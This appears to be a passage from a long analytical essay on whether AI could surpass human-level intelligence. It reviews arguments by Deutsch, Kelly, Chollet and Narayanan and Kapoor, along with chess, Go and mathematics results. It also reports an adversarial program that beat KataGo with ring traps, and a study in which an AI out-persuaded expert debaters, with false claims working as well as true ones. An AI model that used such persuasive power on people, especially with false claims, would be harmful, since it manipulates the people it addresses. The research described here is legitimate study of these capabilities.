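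The physicist Seth Lloyd asked in 2000 how fast any computer could be. Under quantum theory, the number of steps a system can take per second is at most four times its energy divided by Planck's constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy (E = mc²), the maximum is about 5 × 10^50 steps per second, but such a machine would be an explosion. Sotala also cites Lloyd's figure of 10^40 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter, which is between 10^23 and 10^26 times the estimates for the brain.

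Lloyd counted the smallest physical steps, and a useful operation may take a great many of them. Nobody knows how to build anything close to either machine, and heat, cost or manufacturing difficulty would stop engineers long before they reached 10^40. Even if the practical limit were a billion times lower than Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, a one-kilogram computer could still be at least 10^14 times as fast as the brain.

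## Could some other limit keep machines near the human level?

Physics allows computers far faster than the brain, but a fast machine might still reach a point where it has nothing more to gain. There may be nothing it could understand that people can't, or intelligence may not be a single quantity that it could have more of. Extra intelligence may make little difference to the problems that matter, or progress may depend mostly on tools, institutions and experiments. Writers have defended each of these possibilities, though few meant to argue for an upper limit at the human level.

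### Can people already understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could understand. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he concluded that humans and a humanlike AI could have the same kinds of thoughts.

Deutsch's argument is partly about hardware. He argued that a brain can run any computer program, given enough time and memory, so it can differ from a machine only in speed and memory, and people can add both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, he said, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He thought technology could even replace specialised parts of the brain. If someone were born without the part that produces mathematical insight, a device could compute the same signals.

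The other part is about ideas. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces Deutsch's answer from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers will help us, as pencil and paper already have. He wrote that claiming we lack something else is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", and that if we accepted such claims, we need never have given up the myths of Persephone.

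This conclusion is hasty, because Rees imagined facts that somebody else could explain, and such facts are not supernatural. Chimpanzees, for example, can't understand quantum theory, even though it describes the world they live in. Deutsch needs a reason to think that people have no such blind spots, and as one participant in the discussion remarked, we couldn't think of an example even if there were one. Deutsch suggests that understanding arrives in one jump, so that a creature can explain either everything or nothing, but he presents this as a tentative assumption.

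Patel said that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and can't total a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such differences between people are "software", by which he meant culture, knowledge and what a person wants enough to learn. Patel pointed out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unknown trait might lead different parents to treat the twins alike. Patel's argument is stronger here, because nobody has identified such a trait.

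Even if Deutsch is right about range, minds with the same range can differ in performance. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares people to computers that can all run any program in theory but differ in speed and memory. A 1970s computer running a million instructions per second could in principle do any calculation that a machine running 10^14 instructions per second can do. But a job that takes the fast machine a day would take the old one about 270,000 years, if it fitted in the memory at all.

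Deutsch would accept this, because he set speed and memory aside from the start. But he denies that machines could get beyond people who upgrade themselves with the same technology. That may be true, but anyone who needs a machine's speed and memory to keep up with it was behind before the upgrade, and people without the upgrade would still be behind. Another participant in the discussion thought that an upgraded version of himself might come to understand anything, but might still be unable to explain it to his present self. He compared this to explaining the uses of group theory, a branch of algebra, to himself in kindergarten, when he could have learned to manipulate some of the symbols without having any idea why.

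### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is a bundle of many abilities. He argued that zoologists can't rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, as they could if it were one quantity. Squirrels, he wrote, remember the locations of thousands of acorns, which no human could do. He expected machines to develop new ways of thinking, much as engineers achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings rather than flapping wings like birds.

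Machines could still surpass us even if all this is true. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball to explain why. A centre fielder needs to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. Every major-league centre fielder is much better than the post's author at each of these, so we can tell that they are better centre fielders than he is without a single scale of baseball ability.

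Suppose thinking has three parts, and a person scores 5, 7 and 6 on them while a machine scores 8, 9 and 7. The machine ranks higher no matter how the parts are weighted. If it scored 8, 9 and 4, the ranking would depend on the weights, and Kelly's complaint would be fair. Having several dimensions means that some pairs of minds have no definite order, but others can still be ranked.

A commenter on the post asked whether anybody knows the components of intelligence as well as baseball fans know the skills of a centre fielder. Nobody does, but people can compare a machine and a person on tasks without agreeing on which abilities those tasks require. A machine that did better on practically every task would be superior by any reasonable standard.

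Kelly thought that no machine would be better than people at everything. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he wrote, arguing that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He also said that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Such trade-offs exist when resources are fixed, but a designer with more resources can improve everything at once, which is why a new computer is better than a thirty-year-old one at nearly any job. A program can also be a collection of specialists with a way to choose between them. Specialists are easier to combine in software than in physical machines because many programs can share one computer.

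He also asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Temperature, speed and other physical quantities have limits, so he thought intelligence probably has one too. It may well, but the limit could be far above the human level. The fastest sprinter, for example, is about 25 million times slower than light. Kelly's view that minds vary along hundreds of dimensions also makes a human maximum unlikely. Humans would have to be at the top of every dimension, and he had already given several where squirrels or machines are ahead. Kelly expected AI to exceed us in many dimensions and doubted only that one entity would do so in all of them.

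### LeCun, Chollet and "no free lunch"

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree with Kelly that human intelligence is specialised, but take this as a reason to aim beyond it. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They point out that it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best player in history. They conclude that people are bad at chess, and that Carlsen is good only compared with other people. They want machines that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do, and to do useful things that humans can't do at all.

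Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this view of humans in December 2025, arguing that the brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered, as Deutsch's critics had answered him, that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Nothing in this dispute suggests a limit on machines.

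François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular programming library for neural networks, raised the idea of a limit in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, based on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

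For example, suppose someone has to predict the third toss of a coin from the first two, and all eight possible sequences of three tosses are equally likely. The rule "guess the same as the second toss" is right for four of the eight sequences. So is every other rule, because each pair of opening tosses is followed by heads once and by tails once.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the essay "profoundly annoyed" him, and Yudkowsky explained the trouble with this part of it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The theorem treats a world without any patterns as just as likely as ours. In a world with patterns, some methods work much more widely than others. He started with a rule known as Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the chance of another head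 as:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 5/6 chance of heads. A program that always predicts a 73% chance of heads does perfectly on a coin with that bias and badly on others. After a couple of hundred tosses, Laplace's rule predicts that coin almost as well, and it can learn the bias of any other coin too. But the rule only counts heads and tails, so if they alternate, it keeps predicting about 50%, while a person soon notices the pattern. People are therefore more general than Laplace's rule in the world we live in, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why a machine couldn't be more general than people.

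The theorem also applies equally to chimpanzees, people and machines, so it can't put a limit at one of them. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue a more modest point, that with limited resources a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat one that attempts everything. They conclude that nobody should expect one AI to be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry. This disadvantage of generalists applies to humans too, since they are generalists with brains of fixed size.

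They also doubt language models in particular, because these produce their answers one piece at a time and errors can accumulate. In a 2024 lecture, LeCun argued that if each step has a probability e of being wrong, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never notices and repairs one, which is too pessimistic about a model that checks its work. The objection also applies only to language models, and LeCun favours another route, in which machines learn a model of the world and use it to plan.

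### How much room do tasks leave?

Some tasks have a ceiling that people have already reached. A careful child can learn to play noughts and crosses without mistakes, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw with that child. The best human draughts players came close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

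People are poor judges of how close a limit is. In the 1920s the world chess champion José Raúl Capablanca worried that masters were getting so good that nearly every game would end in a draw, and he proposed a larger board with extra pieces. Chess programs now beat every human player, so there was much more room for improvement than he thought.

In other tasks, the difficulty grows so fast that extra ability makes little difference. Suppose a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices, and the only way to solve it is to try all 2^n combinations. Each extra choice doubles the work. Twenty doublings multiply the work by about a million, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

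A person who checked one combination a second for a year, without sleeping, could solve a problem with just under 25 yes-or-no choices. A machine that checked 10^14 a second could solve one with 71 in the same time. Being a hundred trillion times faster doesn't even triple the size of the problem the machine can solve. The steep rise in difficulty therefore shrinks the machine's lead, but its limit is still well above the person's.

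Goldfeder and colleagues point out that many planning problems are this hard in the worst case, but add that planning is still possible in practice. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Thirty cities have about 4.4 × 10^30 possible routes, and checking 10^14 a second would take 1.4 billion years. Yet by 2006 mathematicians had found a route through 85,900 points that they later confirmed was the shortest, using methods that rule out huge families of routes at once. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest route anyway, since one that is 1% longer costs very little more. Worst-case difficulty holds a mind back only if the problem has no structure to exploit, a good approximation isn't enough, and the problem can't be avoided. Codes meet these conditions fairly well because cryptographers design them to.

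Prediction can run into a similar wall. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, then after t days it is:

error = initial error × 2^(t/2)

If errors double about every two days, measurements 1,000 times more accurate allow about ten more doublings before the error gets as large as before, which extends the forecast by about 20 days. The real atmosphere may be less predictable than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that very small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so no improvement in measurement would extend detailed forecasts much beyond two or three weeks. Greater intelligence would not remove that limit. But the limit is above the human level, since a person looking at the sky without instruments or a computer can forecast perhaps a day ahead. A clever planner could also prepare for storms without predicting them, for example by building a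 better sea wall.

Adding up a bill or spotting a badly broken arm on an X-ray is like noughts and crosses, because competent people already get it right nearly every time and a machine could only be faster and cheaper. Predicting share prices may be more like predicting the weather. Designing medicines, proving theorems and writing software don't seem to fit either pattern, because people keep improving on the best earlier work, so that work can't have reached a limit. Biologists spent decades trying to predict the shapes of proteins before AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialised program, became far better at it. Progress had been slow because of the methods people were using, even though much better predictions were possible.

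### Chollet on bodies, tools and culture

Chollet's 2017 essay called the brain one piece in a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak. He added that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read, and that people with exceptionally high IQs today don't take over the world. He concluded that a superhuman mind placed in our society would achieve little more than a clever person does. He thought civilisation as a whole would build superhuman AI over a long time, but that the AIs could build their own superiors "no more than any of us can". MIRI's reply quotes the essay passage by passage.

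*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes the intelligence of an individual from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology. This distinction helps explain how people today, with much the same brains as their ancestors, can do things their ancestors couldn't.

Yudkowsky's best reply was to ask why the same argument doesn't show that humans can't do much better than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings. Our ancestors started in similar surroundings, but their different brains allowed them to create the tools and culture that Chollet was writing about. The careers of people with very high IQs are also weak evidence about a machine whose brain is 100 times larger than a normal human's or runs 10,000 times faster, because no person has a brain like that.

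Yudkowsky also pointed to Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed that knowledge after playing against itself for three days. So a machine doesn't always need to learn what a culture knows before it can outperform it. But Go, like chess, is an unusually easy case because a program can play games very quickly, while a chemist has to wait for each reaction.

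The two disagreed most sharply about research. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been much of a bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't do new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that they might make progress 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that would require thinking to take up about 98% of researchers' time today. Neither man had measurements to support his view, but even a fivefold speed-up would be a great change.

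Chollet also claimed that no self-improving system in the real world grows exponentially, and that science has advanced at a steady pace even though the resources put into it have grown. The world economy is a counterexample to the first claim, as Yudkowsky noted, though it grows slowly, taking over 23 years to double at 3% a year. Like Thorstad's objections to rapid self-improvement, these claims are about how fast machines would pull ahead of us, and give no reason to expect them to stop at our level.

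Kelly used the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that reading and thinking alone won't reveal how cells age, because somebody has to run experiments, and cellular processes take time. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations don't remove the need for experiments, because they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and researchers have to test them against reality.

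The history of physics supports both sides, because progress has sometimes waited for an idea and sometimes for an experiment. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, but nobody explained why until Einstein did in 1915. A better thinker could have used the same data to explain it decades earlier. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists couldn't confirm it until 2012, when they detected it with a large enough collider. More intelligence might have got the collider built sooner, but physicists would still have needed it to confirm the particle.

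### Is human intelligence already nearly perfect?

Chollet later came much closer to putting a limit at the human level. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a more recent post in which Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet wrote that raising it is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, because the improvements eventually become marginal. Towell takes him to mean that people are already near this bound. Machines would still have greater speed and memory, but Chollet thought people could get most of that from outside tools.

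An efficiency can't go above 100%, so Chollet is right that this kind of intelligence must have a maximum. If people were at 90% of it, no machine could learn more than about 11% more efficiently. But a limit on efficiency doesn't limit total output. A ship's engine does far more work than a motorcycle's even if both waste the same share of their fuel. Likewise, a machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could still learn much more, because it could learn from a million times as much experience.

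No measurement puts people at 90% of the limit on learning from examples, or at any other figure. The usual theoretical ideal is the learning done by Hutter's AIXI, which no computer can carry out exactly. Some people learn the same subject from far fewer examples than others do, so most people can't be very close to the limit.

Towell doubted that tools make up for the brain's limits. A notebook can store as much as anyone likes, but people can consider only about seven things at once. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose seven quantities out of 500. Someone who checked one set a second would need 47 million years to check them all, and could still miss a pattern that involves more than seven quantities. Towell thought this was why people failed at protein folding and AlphaFold succeeded.

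That is plausible, though Towell offers no experiment to show that working memory was the obstacle. Also, some patterns that involve many quantities are easy to handle one step at a time. A child can work out whether an even number of 500 switches are on by counting, even though the answer depends on every switch. Once somebody has found a rule like that, the notebook is enough to apply it. Finding the rule is harder, and a machine that could take in all 500 switches at once might have an advantage in doing so.

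### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to absorb AI gradually. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also classes electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan separates three stages: invention, such as a language model; innovation, such as a code editor that uses the model; and diffusion, as people adopt the product and change how they work. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

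This is a reason for AI's effects to arrive slowly, however capable the models become. A factory owner in 1900 with an excellent electric motor could still have needed years to rearrange the factory around it.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions about ability in the essay, quoted in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans ..." at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

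They reason that chance plays a large part in such fields, and that trained people already do about as well as chance allows. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone has, a candidate's chance of winning is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% will score 0.24 on average, and one who knows nothing and says 50% will score 0.25. A superintelligence with the same evidence couldn't average better than 0.24.

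Better evidence would change this. If a machine interviewed a million voters and so had good reason to be 90% sure of the winner, its expected score would fall to 0.09. Some of what looks like chance is therefore missing information, and nobody knows how much of it a very capable forecaster could find.

The conditions also make the predictions narrower than they first appear. A machine could beat every individual forecaster and still fail to beat a trained team with software, and that standard rises as the software improves. A machine unusually good at changing people's political opinions wouldn't refute the prediction about persuasion unless it got them to act against their own interests. The word "meaningfully" is also vague, so people could disagree about whether a prediction had failed.

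*AI is Not Normal Technology* says both predictions are already false or soon will be, and suggests that they may prove as wrong as old doubts about computer chess. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan apparently predicted that chief executives would hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. If this account is accurate, he doesn't expect AI to be limited to the human level at running companies.

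### Which of these limits would be at the human level?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala asks separately how much more capable than humans AI could become and how easily it could get there. Most of the arguments about tools, experiments and slow adoption concern the second question. Waiting for access to a collider or for cautious customers would delay a machine's effect on the world, but it would delay a person's too, and the delay wouldn't make the two equally capable.

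Some problems can be solved only by blind search, and chaos limits how well anyone can predict the weather, but these limits apply to every mind. They reduce what each extra unit of intelligence can achieve, and unaided people are well below the level of ability at which they would be held back by them. Deutsch denies that machines could have kinds of thoughts that people never could, but he allows for any difference in speed and memory. Kelly's objection makes some comparisons between machines and people indefinite, but machines could still come out ahead in the others.

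A limit can hold machines at the human level only if humans have already reached it. Noughts and crosses has such a limit, and so do many routine tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that trained teams have reached one in two fields. Chollet's claim that humans are near the maximum efficiency of learning is much broader, because learning matters to nearly everything. But it covers only efficiency, and he has no measurement to support it.

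None of these limits would stop a machine from surpassing people in most of what they do. But they could make its superiority matter less if the tasks people care about most turned out to have little room for improvement over human performance. For example, a machine might be far better than us at mathematics and still be little help in predicting an election.

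## What do machine results so far show?

Games give the clearest measure of how far machines can surpass people, because a machine and a person can simply play each other and nobody has to mark their answers. Chess players measure strength with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed. A player whose rating is D points higher than an opponent's can expect to score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

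A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the ratings are equal, each player can expect 0.5. If the lead is 800 points, 10^(−D/400) is 0.01, so the stronger player can expect 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player would collect about one point in a hundred games. The scale has no top, so it can register a lead of any size, although large leads take a great many games to measure. (A lead of 1,000 points raises the expected score only from 99.0% to 99.7%.)

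Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, the score the formula predicts for a rating lead of about 58 points. Six games are far too few to measure such a small lead, and Kasparov would have won the match if he had won either of the games he lost. So the result showed rough parity with the best individual player. Lists that rank chess programs by their games against one another now put the best ones around 3,600, while Carlsen's highest rating is 2,882. Programs and people rarely play each other, so the two ratings may not be comparable. If they are, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against the best programs.

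In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, beat that version 100–0. After more training it also beat AlphaGo Master, a program that had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. The Elo formula predicts a score of 87% for a lead of 327 points, close to the actual 89%. By then the programs were well above the best human player and still improving.

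AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimated how long machines took to get from beginner level to the top of the human range. They took about 50 years in chess, more than 30 in Go, and about 20 in the video game StarCraft, though in StarCraft they reached only a high professional level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* uses Moravec's graph, which puts chess programs within the human range by 1957, though AI Impacts could not find where he got his numbers.

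If something special about the human level held machines back, their progress should have slowed near the top of the human range. Go programs did not slow down there, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that they were still improving in the three years after they passed the best human players. But machines have mastered Go, so these results are not evidence about fields where machines might get stuck.

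### The Go programs that amateurs could beat

In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Their program won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was far better than any human, even though amateurs could easily beat their program. The program got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

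*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three attempts to repair the fault. The researchers trained KataGo on positions like those that had fooled it, trained it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Attackers still beat each repaired version with ring-shaped traps. The repairs had mostly taught the program to recognise particular attacks, but it needed a general way to tell whether a ring of stones was alive.

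A human professional would lose to this trick once or twice at most and then look out for it, but KataGo doesn't learn between games. So a program can be far better than every person on average and still worse than an amateur in certain positions. Programs are still ahead in Go, since Pelrine needed a trick that another program had found, and a player without it would lose nearly every game. But we can't tell much about a program's worst mistakes from its high average, and those mistakes matter more in medicine or engineering than in a board game.

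### Does learning from people hold machines at the human level?

Language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote. A perfect imitator would repeat those people's mistakes, which is a reason to expect such a model to become no more capable than they are.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can play chess better than the people whose games it was trained on. Small language models were trained on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. They were given no board or rules. One model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and another trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. At that rating, the first model would be expected to score about 95% of the available points in games against a player rated 1,000, the highest rating allowed in its training data.

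The improvement came from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks its less likely options. If the model has learned to give a move the probability p, then at temperature τ it plays the move with a probability proportional to:

p^(1/τ)

Suppose half the players in a position choose a good move, 30% choose one blunder and 20% choose another. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and blunders half the time. At 0.1, it plays the good move more than 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players the model learned from, and since weak players tend to blunder in different ways, the good move often wins. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, a perfect imitator can't beat the best player it learned from without lowering the temperature, because its results are an average of everyone's.

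Voting has limits, though. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, didn't exceed that rating. These players' moves varied less, and voting can't remove a mistake that most of them make. Zhang and colleagues warned that they had shown only that a model can remove errors, and had no evidence that it could find solutions no human expert could.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. It can follow a different expert on each question, or it can combine skills that its sources had separately. For example, a model trained on medical and legal textbooks may answer a question about both subjects better than most doctors or lawyers could. In either case, the model can surpass every individual source, but its knowledge still comes from the group.

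To get beyond the group, a machine needs another source of knowledge. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expected future systems to become superhuman mainly by acting and learning from the results. David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding successful actions. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their view that the knowledge available from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to determine which ones worked.

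Language models can learn through reinforcement learning too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised one model's score on a competition for gifted American school students from 15.6% to 71%. The training rewarded correct final answers and used no human examples of how to reach them.

It was unclear how much of this was new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that models with such training did better on a single attempt, but that the original models solved at least as many problems with hundreds of attempts. A model that finds the right answer once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of finding it at least once in 256. Training could therefore raise single-attempt scores just by making the model more likely to give an answer it could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia replied the same year that much longer training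 produced solutions that the original model never found in any of its attempts.

The dispute concerned modest amounts of training on problems with known answers. Unsolved problems are a better test of whether machines can get beyond human data, since no person could have written their solutions into that data.

### Why a marked test can't show how far ahead a machine is

*FrontierMath Tier 4* is a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the one problem no model had solved before. Epoch declared that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

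Each mathematician wrote problems in their own specialty, and few could have answered the rest, so the human standard here is the group's combined knowledge. A machine that solved every problem would do better than any one of them could be expected to. But the maximum score is 100%, so a machine slightly better than the group and one a thousand times better would both get full marks.

A test's answer key may also be wrong. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect mathematician will score 98%. A machine that scores 99% must have given some of the same wrong answers, so a higher score near the top of such a test can be a sign of error rather than ability.

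According to Freedom to Tinker (2018), a Princeton technology blog, people's error rate on a test stays the same while a machine's tends to fall exponentially and keeps falling past the human rate. Suppose people get 5% of the questions wrong, and a machine's error rate starts at 10% and halves every year. The machine's score rises from 90% to 95%, then to 97.5% and 98.75%. The gains look smaller each year although its error rate is still halving, so a reader of the scores could easily think the machine was approaching a limit near the human level.

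Programs have passed the human score on ImageNet, a test in which they name the main object in a photograph and are graded against answers supplied by people. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, and then improved for another five. They made so few errors by then that there was little room to measure how much better they had become. Measuring a large lead requires a test without a human answer key, such as a contest, an unsolved problem, or a prediction that later events will confirm or refute.

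### Problems that nobody had solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, keeps a list of them online. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Bloom explained that the model had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about, which was useful but showed skill at searching rather than at solving open problems.

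Later claims have been much stronger. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released, including solutions to three Erdős problems. They came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, and that none of the ten had been peer-reviewed. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

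Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how often Astra failed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, an OpenAI researcher admitted to unsuccessful attempts on other major problems but did not say how many. Ten successes in 20 attempts would be astonishing, but ten in 10,000 would suggest that the model was mainly good at solving the easiest problems.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the missing number for a different set of problems. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his list, favouring those he thought both difficult and important. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write the solution in Lean. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

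Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets. It solved five of the 68 problems at least once, for a total of more than $220,000, or $44,000 for each problem solved. It solved one problem in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three.

This test compares the machine with every mathematician who has ever worked on the problems, which is the highest standard available. People had solved none of the 68 problems and the machine solved two, so it surpassed the whole profession on those two and equalled it on the other 66. Its score of 3% therefore doesn't mean it did 97% worse than humans. Three hundred dollars buys a few hours of a mathematician's time, and few mathematicians would expect to solve even one of these problems in a few hours. However, many mathematicians may have thought only briefly about some of them.

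The requirement to use Lean probably lowered the score too. An OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points. Its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because nobody had yet translated a theorem it relied on.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had released that month. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this difficulty. OpenAI's solutions don't count towards the benchmark score because the company didn't work within Epoch's budget, but the budget hardly matters to the claim that machines can go beyond human knowledge.

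### Persuasion

Persuasion is one of the two fields in which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on that prediction.

They ran four experiments in which nearly 7,000 people were the targets of persuasion. In three of them, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

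| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the human persuaders was reliably better than the AI.

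The AI's advantage seems to come from speed, in Bostrom's sense of the term. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and these data show no sign that the AI had better arguments.

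In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7, although the canvassers' firm had collected money for the charity for years.

Most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, people who had talked to the AI and answered again had kept 1.9 points of their original 12.9-point shift, and any effect from the human persuaders was undetectable. The effect on donations had disappeared by a second offer about four and a half months later.

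These results make Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning look doubtful, at least for typed conversation between strangers. If debating champions were near the limit of persuasion, a machine shouldn't have outperformed them by 50%. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands, because it concerned getting people to act against their own interests, and neither giving pennies to a children's charity nor changing one's mind about a policy obviously does that. The human persuaders also worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text, so they set a lower standard than the trained teams with software that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

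### Forecasting

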